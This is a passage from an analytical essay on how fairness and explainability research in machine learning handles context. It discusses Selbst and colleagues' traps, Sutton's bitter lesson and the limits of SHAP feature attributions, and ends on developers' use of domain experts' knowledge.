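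Researchers have techniques for moving a model to a new setting, called domain adaptation. X stands for the inputs, such as a defendant's age and record, and Y for the outcome, such as missing a hearing. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination. It equals P(X), how common each kind of defendant is, times P(Y | X), how likely that kind of defendant is to miss a hearing. If a new court sees a larger share of young defendants, but they miss hearings as often as young defendants did in the old court, only P(X) has changed. An engineer can correct for this by weighting each training example by P_new(X) / P_old(X), so that young defendants count for more. If P(Y | X) has changed as well, the engineer will usually need some outcomes from the new court.

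Selbst and colleagues object that this treats context merely as a shift in the joint distribution. They make the point only briefly, but an example supports it. Two courts could have identical distributions, yet one could use the score to decide whom to jail and the other to decide who gets a reminder and a bus ticket. A false alarm would jail someone needlessly in the first court but only waste a bus fare in the second, and comparing the distributions would not reveal this difference. Still, the distribution captures a good deal of what people mean by context. If defendants in one county miss hearings because buses are rare, local data will show more missed hearings, though it may not show why.

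The argument also applies more to finished systems than to methods. Researchers could use the same procedure in many courts, studying each court, choosing assumptions that fit it and then training a model. Selbst and colleagues mention French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. The same theory of electricity still applied in the villages, which needed different arrangements for sharing and payment.

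### The solutionism trap

Someone could avoid the portability trap and still build something nobody needed. Selbst and colleagues define the solutionism trap as failing to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. They think fairness researchers are prone to it because they start with a model and work outwards, adding more of the social setting at each step. This can produce a very good model without anyone asking whether to build one.

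"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes two situations in which adding more detail to a model won't help. In one, the model has to use a single definition of fairness, but people disagree about what is fair or their views are changing. In the other, the setting is too complex to model or depends on things that nobody can measure. The paper recommends going through the traps it identifies in reverse, starting with solutionism. Before designing a pretrial risk score, researchers would compare it with what judges already do and with policies that make a score unnecessary, such as releasing most people charged with non-violent offenses.

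This advice is sensible, and it applies to the alternatives too. If a setting is too complex to model, it may also be too complex for a judge or a new policy to handle. Selbst and colleagues also accept that a score will sometimes be the best option or a legal requirement, so the advice doesn't amount to opposing technology.

In a more recent critique, *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, Reiber (2026) examines "mechanism design for social good", a research programme whose founders proposed using algorithms and incentives to improve the allocation of housing, among other things. Reiber objects that they take the housing market as given and look for better waiting lists. This seems a fair description of the programme's limits, though someone on a waiting list might still reasonably want a better one.

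### What machine-learning papers value

These critics mostly argue from examples, but Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) counted the values expressed in research papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable, more than 3,500 in total. They started with a list of ethical principles and added other values they found. Pairs of researchers coded 40 percent of the papers and agreed on 87 percent of the sentence labels, but their agreement about which values each paper contained was only moderate after correcting for chance.

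Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the papers and generalisation in 89. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society, 17 named a need without justifying its connection to the work, 11 justified the connection to some extent, and four did so rigorously. Only two mentioned that the work might do harm.

The figure for generalisation is weaker evidence of universalism than it looks. Birhane and colleagues applied the label both to usefulness across many tasks and to good performance on new samples, which even a model for a single village needs if it is to learn rather than memorise. They also chose the most cited papers, which will tend to describe methods that suit many problems because other researchers cite methods they can use. The figures on societal need are stronger evidence. Authors often claimed that their models generalised, but they rarely gave reasons to expect this beyond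 the datasets they had chosen.

Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19. A company with customers in many countries has an obvious reason to prefer methods that work in all of them. But university researchers also valued generalisation, so commercial interest is at most part of the explanation.

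A newer and much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. It detects ten values automatically, using word lists developed from 1,032 hand-labelled sentences. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance. The emphasis on generality therefore seems more typical of AI than of computing as a whole. The study reports no share comparable to the earlier finding about societal need. Word lists can miss values that authors express indirectly, which is why Birhane's team read the papers themselves.

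*Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) reports this culture even in conference tracks for applied work, where authors still tend to support their claims only with scores on standard datasets. For more than thirty years, one smaller conference has asked for evidence from systems in actual use, so researchers know how to reward such evidence but mostly choose not to.

### The case for general methods

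Researchers also have good reasons to prefer general methods, the simplest being that one place seldom has enough data. Suppose a clinic has given a drug to 25 patients and wants to estimate how often it makes people ill. If the true local rate is 20 percent, the clinic's estimate will typically be off by √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or eight percentage points. A reliable national figure will be the better guess unless the true local rate differs from it by more than that. With 2,500 patients, the typical error falls to 0.8 points, and the clinic should usually trust its own records. Pooling data from many places therefore helps most where local data is scarce and local conditions are close to average. It does the most damage in small communities that differ greatly from everyone else, because they have too few records for anyone to detect the difference.

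*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) contains evidence that both local experience and experience from elsewhere are useful. The researchers asked language models to rank changes to an AI experiment by how well they would work, and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate comparison, lessons that came only from other settings raised it from 0.628 to 0.729. Experience from the same setting seems to have helped more, though the comparisons had different starting points.

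General methods are also cheap to reuse. The Ohio city that bought a translator covering 55 languages could hardly have paid for 55 separate projects, and speakers of the rarest languages would probably have come last. Many places have to choose between a general tool and no tool, although a poor translator may be worse than none in an emergency. Reuse can also save the effort of learning the same things again. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he points out that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital system could learn once and pass on a copy.

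Researchers also want methods they can compare. When they test their methods on the same data, others can check their claims, and it is harder for a persuasive explanation to conceal a weak method. Critics need these comparisons too, because to show that a translation system serves Nepali speakers worse than Spanish speakers, someone has to measure both in the same way. *Dead Zone of Accountability* describes the mistake of treating a good score on a shared test as proof of a benefit to society.

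### The bitter lesson

The most influential argument for generality is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He claims that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods which use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers can improve a system most easily by building in what they know about the subject. But over a somewhat longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms the specialized system.

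The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, programs that learn from examples replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers who build "how we think we think" into their programs will eventually lose out.

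Sutton argues in his essay that specialists' efforts to build in human knowledge have crowded out better, general methods, rather than the reverse. He says that the two need not conflict, but that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other. He adds that researchers become attached to the knowledge they have built in, and that it complicates their systems in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

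His examples are real, but he chose them, and some are unusually favourable. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, which isn't possible with something like evictions. Which method is "most effective" also depends on what people measure. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) uses deep learning, the approach behind today's large models, to show how values shape which types of model the field pursues.

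By late 2026, general-purpose models have nevertheless borne out much of what Sutton predicted. A single language model can now translate, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, tasks for which researchers used to build separate systems. Programmers have even seen specialized methods become obsolete within a few months. *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) lists elaborate prompts and workflows that people designed to get better code out of one model and that the next model made pointless. It cites a test of 26 sets of instructions for checking code, in which models given no extra instructions did well above average. The title of *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) suggests that there are still exceptions, where a model benefits from assumptions about a particular field that are built in before it sees any data.

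Sutton is less sure than his admirers that language models are an example of the lesson. He told Patel that they use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He also described the lesson as an observation about the past 70 years that might not hold for the next 70.

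### Hand-coded rules and local facts

In Sutton's examples, rules that researchers wrote from human expertise did worse than patterns that programs found for themselves. Most of that expertise was not local. Chess masters think about the game the same way in Moscow and Manila, and people everywhere have a vocal tract. The fact that Bhutanese-Nepali residents of an Ohio city text in Latin letters is local, and no amount of computation will supply it to a model that has never been given such messages or a description of them. The instructions that Zmiev says programmers should throw away are similar to the rules written from chess expertise, because they tell a model how to work. A programmer who deletes them still has to tell the model what the customer wants.

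Tests of language models support the same conclusion. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) gave models programming tasks in six new areas with their own specialised tools. Models that solved more than 90 percent of the problems in an ordinary coding test on the first try solved fewer than 10 percent of these tasks. The models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do much better, but the gap shows how little general skill can help without particular facts. In one setting in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, the weakest of 13 models did better with lessons from earlier experiments than the strongest did without them.

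Sutton agrees that such facts matter. In Patel's interview, he said people take a while to become useful in a job because the world is too big for anyone to teach them everything in advance. They have to learn the "little idiosyncrasies" of the people they work with, who differ from the average person. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning in this way. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants a general method for acquiring local knowledge. He also distinguishes general methods from models that work well in new situations, and told Patel that nothing in current training methods ensures that a model will generalise well.

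The bitter lesson is a strong argument against writing rules by hand but a weak one against asking local people what they know. Engineers who accept it will want examples from them, such as thousands of real text messages, more than an interpreter's theory of how people text. Residents might then supply a lot of data without anyone consulting them about the tool.

Sutton's lesson also doesn't cover how to choose goals. He calls the reward, the number that a learning system is trained to increase, "arbitrary". In chess the rules determine the reward, but in a city somebody has to choose it. A dispatch system that learned from every 911 call might get faster at sending ambulances to people who needed a social worker instead.

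## How does a universal method for explaining models leave out context?

A bank that refuses someone a loan because of a model's output may have to tell them why. If the model combines hundreds of inputs in complicated ways, nobody at the bank can work out the reason by reading its code. Many data scientists turn to feature importance methods, which give each of the model's inputs, or features, such as income, a number for how much it contributed to an output. The same software can produce these numbers for a loan model or a cancer model.

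In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), Hancox-Li and Kumar draw on feminist epistemology to criticize researchers who call a method's properties "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose. They see this as a case of Haraway's "god trick". Their main example is SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. Suppose some people run a business together and want to pay each person according to their contribution. This is difficult because a person's contribution depends on who else is there. A cook may add a lot to a business that has a kitchen and nothing to one that doesn't. The rule, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is to imagine the partners joining one at a time, note how much the profit rises when each one joins, and average this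 over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of partner i, v(S) is the profit a group S would make by itself, and S is the set of partners who joined before i. The sum covers all n! orders in which n partners can join.

In SHAP, the features are the partners, and the profit is the model's output for one person. For v(S), an analyst uses the output they would expect if they knew only the features in S. If they knew nothing about the person, they would expect the average output.

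Shapley values satisfy the completeness axiom, where an axiom is a property that someone requires a method to have. This axiom requires the importance numbers, φ₁ to φₙ, to add up to the difference between the model's output for a person, f(x), and a baseline, f(x′). As an equation, f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + … + φₙ. In SHAP, the baseline is the average output.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list three more axioms in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Under symmetry, partners who always contribute the same amount get the same share. Under the dummy axiom, a partner who never contributes anything gets nothing. Under additivity, a partner's shares in two games add up to their share in the combined game. The Shapley value is the only division of the full profit that satisfies all three.

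The proof covers only how to divide v, which somebody has to choose first. People find it persuasive because, if every axiom is reasonable, any rival method must break a reasonable rule, so there seems to be no need to compare methods for each new use. The proof is also equally valid for a bank and a hospital. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) still introduces the Shapley value as the unique solution with "desirable properties to guarantee fairness".

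### One model, two explanations

Suppose a loan model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant lives in a richer neighbourhood and 0 otherwise. Each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two match for 90 percent of applicants. The model outputs x₁, where 1 means approval, and ignores the neighbourhood. An analyst wants to explain the output for someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

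There are two common ways to choose v. In the "interventional" version, the analyst fixes the known features and fills in the others as if they were unrelated to the known ones. In the "observational" version, the analyst uses the known features to predict the others. The two versions differ only when the analyst knows the neighbourhood but not the income. The chance of a high income is then still 0.5 in the interventional version, which ignores the correlation between the two features, but 0.9 in the observational version, which takes it into account.

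| What the analyst knows | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, there are two orders to average. In the interventional version, income adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes first, and the neighbourhood then adds 1 − 1 = 0. If the neighbourhood comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and income then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The averages are 0.5 for income and 0 for the neighbourhood.

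In the observational version, putting income first gives the same numbers, 0.5 and 0. But if the neighbourhood comes first, it adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for income. Averaging the two orders gives income (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3 and the neighbourhood (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2.

Both pairs of numbers satisfy completeness because each adds up to 0.5, the difference between this person's output and the average. Each pair is also the unique Shapley solution for its own choice of v, so we can't use completeness or uniqueness to choose between them.

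Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same example with features that always agree, where the observational version gives both features 0.25. They consider this a mistake because the model does not depend on the second feature. The dummy axiom does not prevent it, because that axiom applies to v, and in the observational version knowing the neighbourhood changes what the analyst expects.

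### What an applicant, an auditor and a developer need

An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 0, whom the bank refuses, gets the same numbers with minus signs. If they want to know what to change, the interventional numbers are better, because moving house without earning more would not change the output. From the observational numbers, they might conclude that moving would get them two-fifths of the way to an approval.

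An auditor might be looking for signs of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, often because of their race. The interventional value of 0 for the neighbourhood is correct, but it could reassure the auditor too much, because the model approves 90 percent of applicants from the richer neighbourhood and 10 percent from the other. The observational value of 0.2 is at least some sign of this gap. But a model that used only the neighbourhood and ignored income would have the two observational values reversed, with 0.3 for the neighbourhood and 0.2 for income. An auditor who saw only the observational values could hardly tell whether a lender used only income or only the neighbourhood. Counting approvals by neighbourhood would be simpler and more informative.

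The interventional version seems to suit a developer looking for a bug, because it shows which inputs the model uses. But calculating it requires running the model on combinations of features that may never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Changing the third input alone creates a case unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output there may mean very little. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases, so the explanations looked fair.

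Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley values. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the interventional version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the observational version as standard.

### Hancox-Li and Kumar's three charges

Hancox-Li and Kumar first criticize researchers for treating universality as a virtue. These researchers derive methods from axioms that are supposed to appeal to everybody, and some hope for a single benchmark to rank all explanations. But even game theorists had doubts about the additivity axiom, which one textbook calls "mathematically convenient". Completeness suits a model that adds up separate effects, but many models combine their inputs in other ways. For example, if a model multiplies two unrelated inputs that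 each average zero, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and SHAP assigns 0.5 to each. The sum is right, but you can't tell from the two numbers that neither input has any effect on the expected output without the other. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that completeness may be appropriate for some purposes, but they object to presenting it as obviously right for all of them.

They also accuse researchers of evaluating explanations from the model's point of view. They criticize *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which both of SHAP's creators co-wrote. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from a lending site to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The predicted risk fell much further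 with the interventional ranking. They concluded that being "true to the model" is best for most uses of explanations.

Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that real applicants can seldom change one feature at a time. Someone who moves to a better-paid job, for instance, also shortens their time with their current employer. Their objection is stronger because, in the type of model that Chen and colleagues used, a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the predicted risk, on the model's own scale, changes when the feature is set to its average. The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to do better on this test. But the observational version doesn't solve the applicant's problem either, since it describes which features tend to occur together, and an applicant needs to know what would happen if they changed something.

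The final criticism is that SHAP comes as software that anyone can attach to a model and that hides the details of the calculation. Someone can produce a SHAP chart in minutes without learning that there was a choice of v. Hancox-Li and Kumar connect this packaging to the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues found in fairness research.

### How data scientists read the charts

Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) for evidence on packaging. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data, along with a tool for explaining it. They had planted problems in the data or the questions. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made high incomes look unusually common at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this problem. On average,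 participants identified 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who used the explanation tool SHAP reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed about half of them doctored charts that made the least important features look the most important. Those who saw the doctored charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

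This is good evidence that people trust such charts too much. It is weaker evidence against Shapley values, because around half of the participants used a different tool, which charts a simpler kind of model directly. Those participants read their charts more accurately than the SHAP users did, but they overtrusted them too. Kaur and colleagues also did not test a group without a tool, so the data scientists might have missed just as many problems without one.

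### Participation, context and deliberate ambiguity

As their first remedy, Hancox-Li and Kumar propose that people affected by a model, especially marginalised people, help design its explanations. Most data scientists, for example, have never waited for public housing and may not know what someone on the waiting list would want explained. Hancox-Li and Kumar add that participation does not solve every problem.

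They also want researchers to evaluate explanations in context, with the people who will use them and on the decisions those people make. A few researchers have done this. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) had people check a model's alerts in simplified tasks, with and without SHAP, and suggests that SHAP alone may not be very useful for this work. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, went further and used real fraud analysts and a model already in service. The analysts first saw only the transaction, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too, so the researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) added a kind of placebo, an explanation made of random features.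 The drawback of such studies is their small size; the placebo study had three analysts, too few to assign different people to different conditions.

A more unusual proposal is to design charts that can be read in more than one way, for example by marking the values of correlated features as uncertain or showing several explanations side by side. Hancox-Li and Kumar mention a display that represented categories of email by the shape of a plant, which readers would be unlikely to mistake for a precise measurement. Such charts might make a data scientist stop and think. But in the study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant who got confused about the SHAP numbers eventually stopped using the tool. Ambiguous charts could also help a bank that doesn't want to give a refused applicant a clear reason.

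### Later results on the limits of Shapley values

Researchers have since found more reasons for caution, the most general of which comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied methods, including SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a property related to additivity. They proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only the numbers these methods produce has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output.

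In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x varies around zero so that the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. Any change in x would lower their score, but the positive value might lead them to think that a larger x would raise it. Because of completeness, the Shapley value reflects how far the score is from the average, which reveals little about the effect of a small change.

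The theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all their tests. Simpler methods sometimes did better, particularly on tables of data. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing the model directly by running it many times with small changes.

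*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two features carry almost the same information, ranking one above the other cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. The paper uses the example of a credit model that includes both income and the ratio of debt to income. Training often involves some randomness, so retraining on the same data can produce an equally good model that relies more on the other feature. A ranking that stays the same will then be wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie. A computer has checked the proof, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties. This is useful to a developer, but an applicant's refusal came from one particular model, whose ranking may differ from the average.

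The way people record data also affects the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that ordinary choices, such as putting ages into brackets, can change SHAP values a great deal even when the trained model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping values this way changed the model's decision for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people, but materially changed the SHAP explanation for a large majority. The overall ranking of features barely changed, so a developer who checked only the ranking would probably miss the changes to individual explanations.

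Some of these problems may be fixable. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters for a prediction and a positive value to one that doesn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes this to the usual choice of v and proposes another that avoids the known failures. If that works, a better general method would fix these flaws, though it would still need testing on the questions people bring to it.

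### Does the argument need feminism?

Axioms make assumptions explicit, an advantage that Hancox-Li and Kumar underrate. If an experienced loan officer says that income mattered most, it may be hard to find out what the officer means by "mattered". But the completeness axiom has an exact definition, so critics could construct the cases where it misleads. Haraway wanted researchers to say where they are looking from, and publishing an axiom does part of that. Hancox-Li and Kumar don't want to abandon formal methods, and they do grant that axioms help when an explanation looks wrong and nobody knows whether to blame the model or the method.

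Their advice to choose a method by its purpose also has plenty of support from people who never mention feminism. Chen and colleagues had already called the choice of v "application dependent". They recommended the observational version for finding genes that affect a drug's success, because the goal there is to learn about biology rather than one model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise matches each version to the question it answers. Bilodeau and colleagues used a proof to support similar advice. This agreement makes the advice more credible, but it also suggests that ordinary good practice is enough to justify it.

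Feminist epistemology also addresses whose purpose counts. Chen and colleagues had loan applicants in mind, but they simulated them. A researcher following Harding would have started from the lives of people who had been refused loans, and would probably have learned early that they can't change one thing at a time. Still, Hancox-Li and Kumar took this point from earlier work on explaining credit decisions. They didn't interview applicants or test whether explanations designed with marginalised people work better.

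The loan example shows where such people's knowledge could enter the calculation. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of the Shapley value in which analysts use only the orders that fit what they know about causes. Suppose that income determines where people live, so income comes first. The observational version then gives income 0.5 and the neighbourhood 0. But if the neighbourhood determines income, through its schools and the jobs nearby, the neighbourhood comes first and gets 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for income. The 90 percent agreement is the same in both cases, so analysts can't use it to tell which is true. Residents might know, or at least know what to investigate. Kumar and colleagues consider this heavy dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation. Standard SHAP doesn't need that knowledge because it averages over both orders.

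## Do AI developers use or displace the knowledge of people in the field?

Most research on how AI developers work finds that they seek out people who know the field, but ask them for data much more often than for advice on what to build. Developers depend on people such as nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers, who know things that no dataset contains. An analyst who needs to know whether income determines where people live, for example, could ask residents. Researchers have studied developers by watching them work, interviewing them and counting what they report in their papers.

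### Expert systems and common sense

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as facts and rules, which the program used to draw conclusions. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed the people who built these systems. As Díaz and Smith (2024) recount in *What Makes An Expert?*, she noticed that the builders treated knowledge as a set of rules that apply in every context. They commonly consulted one expert or a very small group, which would be enough if doctors at different hospitals, for example, all followed the same rules.

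Forsythe also described the "deletion of the social", which Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, explains as a preference for codified technical knowledge over knowledge of people and their circumstances. The builders called building systems "work", but not the meetings and interviews that this required. They found interviewing experts boring and did not count secretaries as members of the lab. Forsythe thought this made their medical systems less useful.

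These builders were the kind of researcher Sutton criticises for relying too much on human knowledge. Developers can therefore leave out local knowledge even while trying hard to include human knowledge.

Alison Adam made a related argument about common sense in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). She examined Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record everyday knowledge as formal statements, such as that people stop buying things once they die. Cyc's builders decided what counted as common sense largely by consulting their own, and Adam argued that the "everyone" who was supposed to know these things resembled an educated, middle-class Western man. Her philosophical argument, which draws on feminist epistemology, explains how one group's outlook could pass for everybody's, but it does not show how many of Cyc's statements were affected.

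### What developers ask experts to do

Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers about building machine-learning systems to see what experts did in each project. Experts supplied data, such as labels, in 37 instances, and explained or checked facts in 32. They helped design the system in four instances, and in four they helped decide what it should predict and how people should use it. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of the work.

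Fifty-one of the papers give no criteria for what made someone an expert. Those that do usually cite education or a profession. By that standard, a Nepali speaker in Ohio who knows how her neighbours text would probably not count as an expert.

These counts are the best available evidence on how common exclusion is, but they could understate or overstate it. Díaz and Smith found the papers by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert", so their sample probably over-represents projects that took experts seriously. But authors may leave out conversations with experts that shaped a project, and commercial teams may work differently from people who write papers.

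Supplying data can be a substantial contribution, too. In one of the projects, doctors who had treated sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, made decisions in simulations based on their experience instead of guidelines. This might capture skills they could not put into words, like those of the physician who noticed tremors without knowing it. But labelling cases does not let doctors tell the developers that they are predicting the wrong thing.

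*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of a start-up, describes a team planning its work with radiologists. The chief executive summed up the plan as "annotate and build, annotate and build". When someone asked whether to employ the radiologists full time, a colleague doubted that the team would know what to do with them and suggested using consultants. People who label data through online platforms tend to have even less influence. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 52 people who commission this work. They point out that annotators know the data best but often have no part in important discussions about it.

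### Patrollers, farmers and health workers

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) looked at what happens when developers lack such knowledge. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. They studied "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further problems, sometimes two or three years later.

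One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong. The developers then worked more closely with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were short of resources, so following the model could have concentrated patrols in some areas and left others open to poachers. This is good evidence of exclusion, at least at first, because the patrollers had knowledge that the developers needed to build the model but learned of only after deployment.

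Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people, and 23 of them (43 percent) described a cascade that started because developers had to make decisions about data without knowing enough about the subject. Many had worked with experts, but mainly to collect data or to find out why a model was failing. The researchers recruited people through their contacts and developer communities and chose high-stakes projects, so the 43 percent is not an estimate for AI in general. It also includes only problems that developers had noticed, and the poaching team might not have noticed theirs if the patrollers had kept quiet.

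Some developers saw the people in the field as the problem. One researcher complained that data collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded every hour instead of every five minutes, making the data useless. But collecting data was often extra work on top of an existing job. A health worker in India told a start-up founder that they had once collected good data but lost interest because their pay had stayed at 3,000 rupees a month.

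*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on interviews with 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated local experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, they blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling because the work leaves so much of the experts' skill unused. According to Díaz and Smith, the developers failed to recognise these workers' insights into the difficulties of collecting the data and formulating the problem.

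The interviews are strong evidence of how these developers saw their partners, since few people would invent such attitudes to impress a researcher. But because the interviewees were the developers, the interviews are weaker evidence of what the farmers knew.

Some projects in these settings went differently. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of a few data collectors who learned enough from AI projects to start businesses, for example in identifying seeds. In *Looking for Ground Truths*, a designer at Wadhwani AI describes visiting a village in Rajasthan to improve the organization's pest-management tool for cotton farmers. She first asked farmers about their daily routine during the cotton season and only later about technical matters. This is a developer's account of her own good practice, so it shows that such visits happen but not how much difference they make.

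*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), also led by Sambasivan, drew on 36 interviews and an analysis of how organisations in India use algorithms. It found that several assumptions of Western fairness research do not hold in India. For example, members of a family may share a phone, so data from one account can describe several people. Researchers who check a model for bias by race and gender may also overlook caste.

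This study is better evidence against universalism than the poaching case is. The poaching team may simply have consulted the patrollers too late, but a fairness researcher with plenty of time and money could still assume that each account belongs to one person. Selbst and colleagues' portability trap describes that mistake well.

### Whose complaints count

Developers can also ignore knowledge within their own team. Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023, most of them in North America or Europe, about ethics in their work. Many saw ethics as a chore. One engineer disliked that filling in a model card, a short document about a model's uses and limits, was "subjective", because a colleague might answer differently. His team was trying to automate the cards by calculating numbers from the model and its data, and he wasn't sure whether a person needed to answer the questions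 at all.

Widder contrasts this with a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality. Her team's software showed every user white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for a way to use the system with one hand. She cited papers on the benefits of diversity, and when that failed, she told the team how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Someone told her that nobody had asked for these features. The company did not add them, and the team made the hands grey instead.

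Widder concludes that ethical concerns gain authority when people express them in numbers, while concerns based on personal experience often do not. The virtual reality case supports only part of this conclusion. The woman's colleagues dismissed her experience, but they had already dismissed the published research. The reason they gave was commercial, since "nobody" seems to have meant no paying customer, so a statistic might not have persuaded them either.

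Numbers can help, though. Widder gives the example of Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the accuracy of facial analysis varied with gender and skin type. People have since cited their results in testimony to the US Congress. Widder wants researchers to keep measuring, but to be clear about what their measurements leave out.

Another of his interviewees worked on a body-scanning app. Team members volunteered to try it on themselves and worried that it could make some users feel worse about their bodies, so they added a tutorial to prepare users for results that might shock them. The team had also grown close enough to discuss such concerns, which may have mattered more than whether anyone had quantitative data.

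### The nurses at Duke

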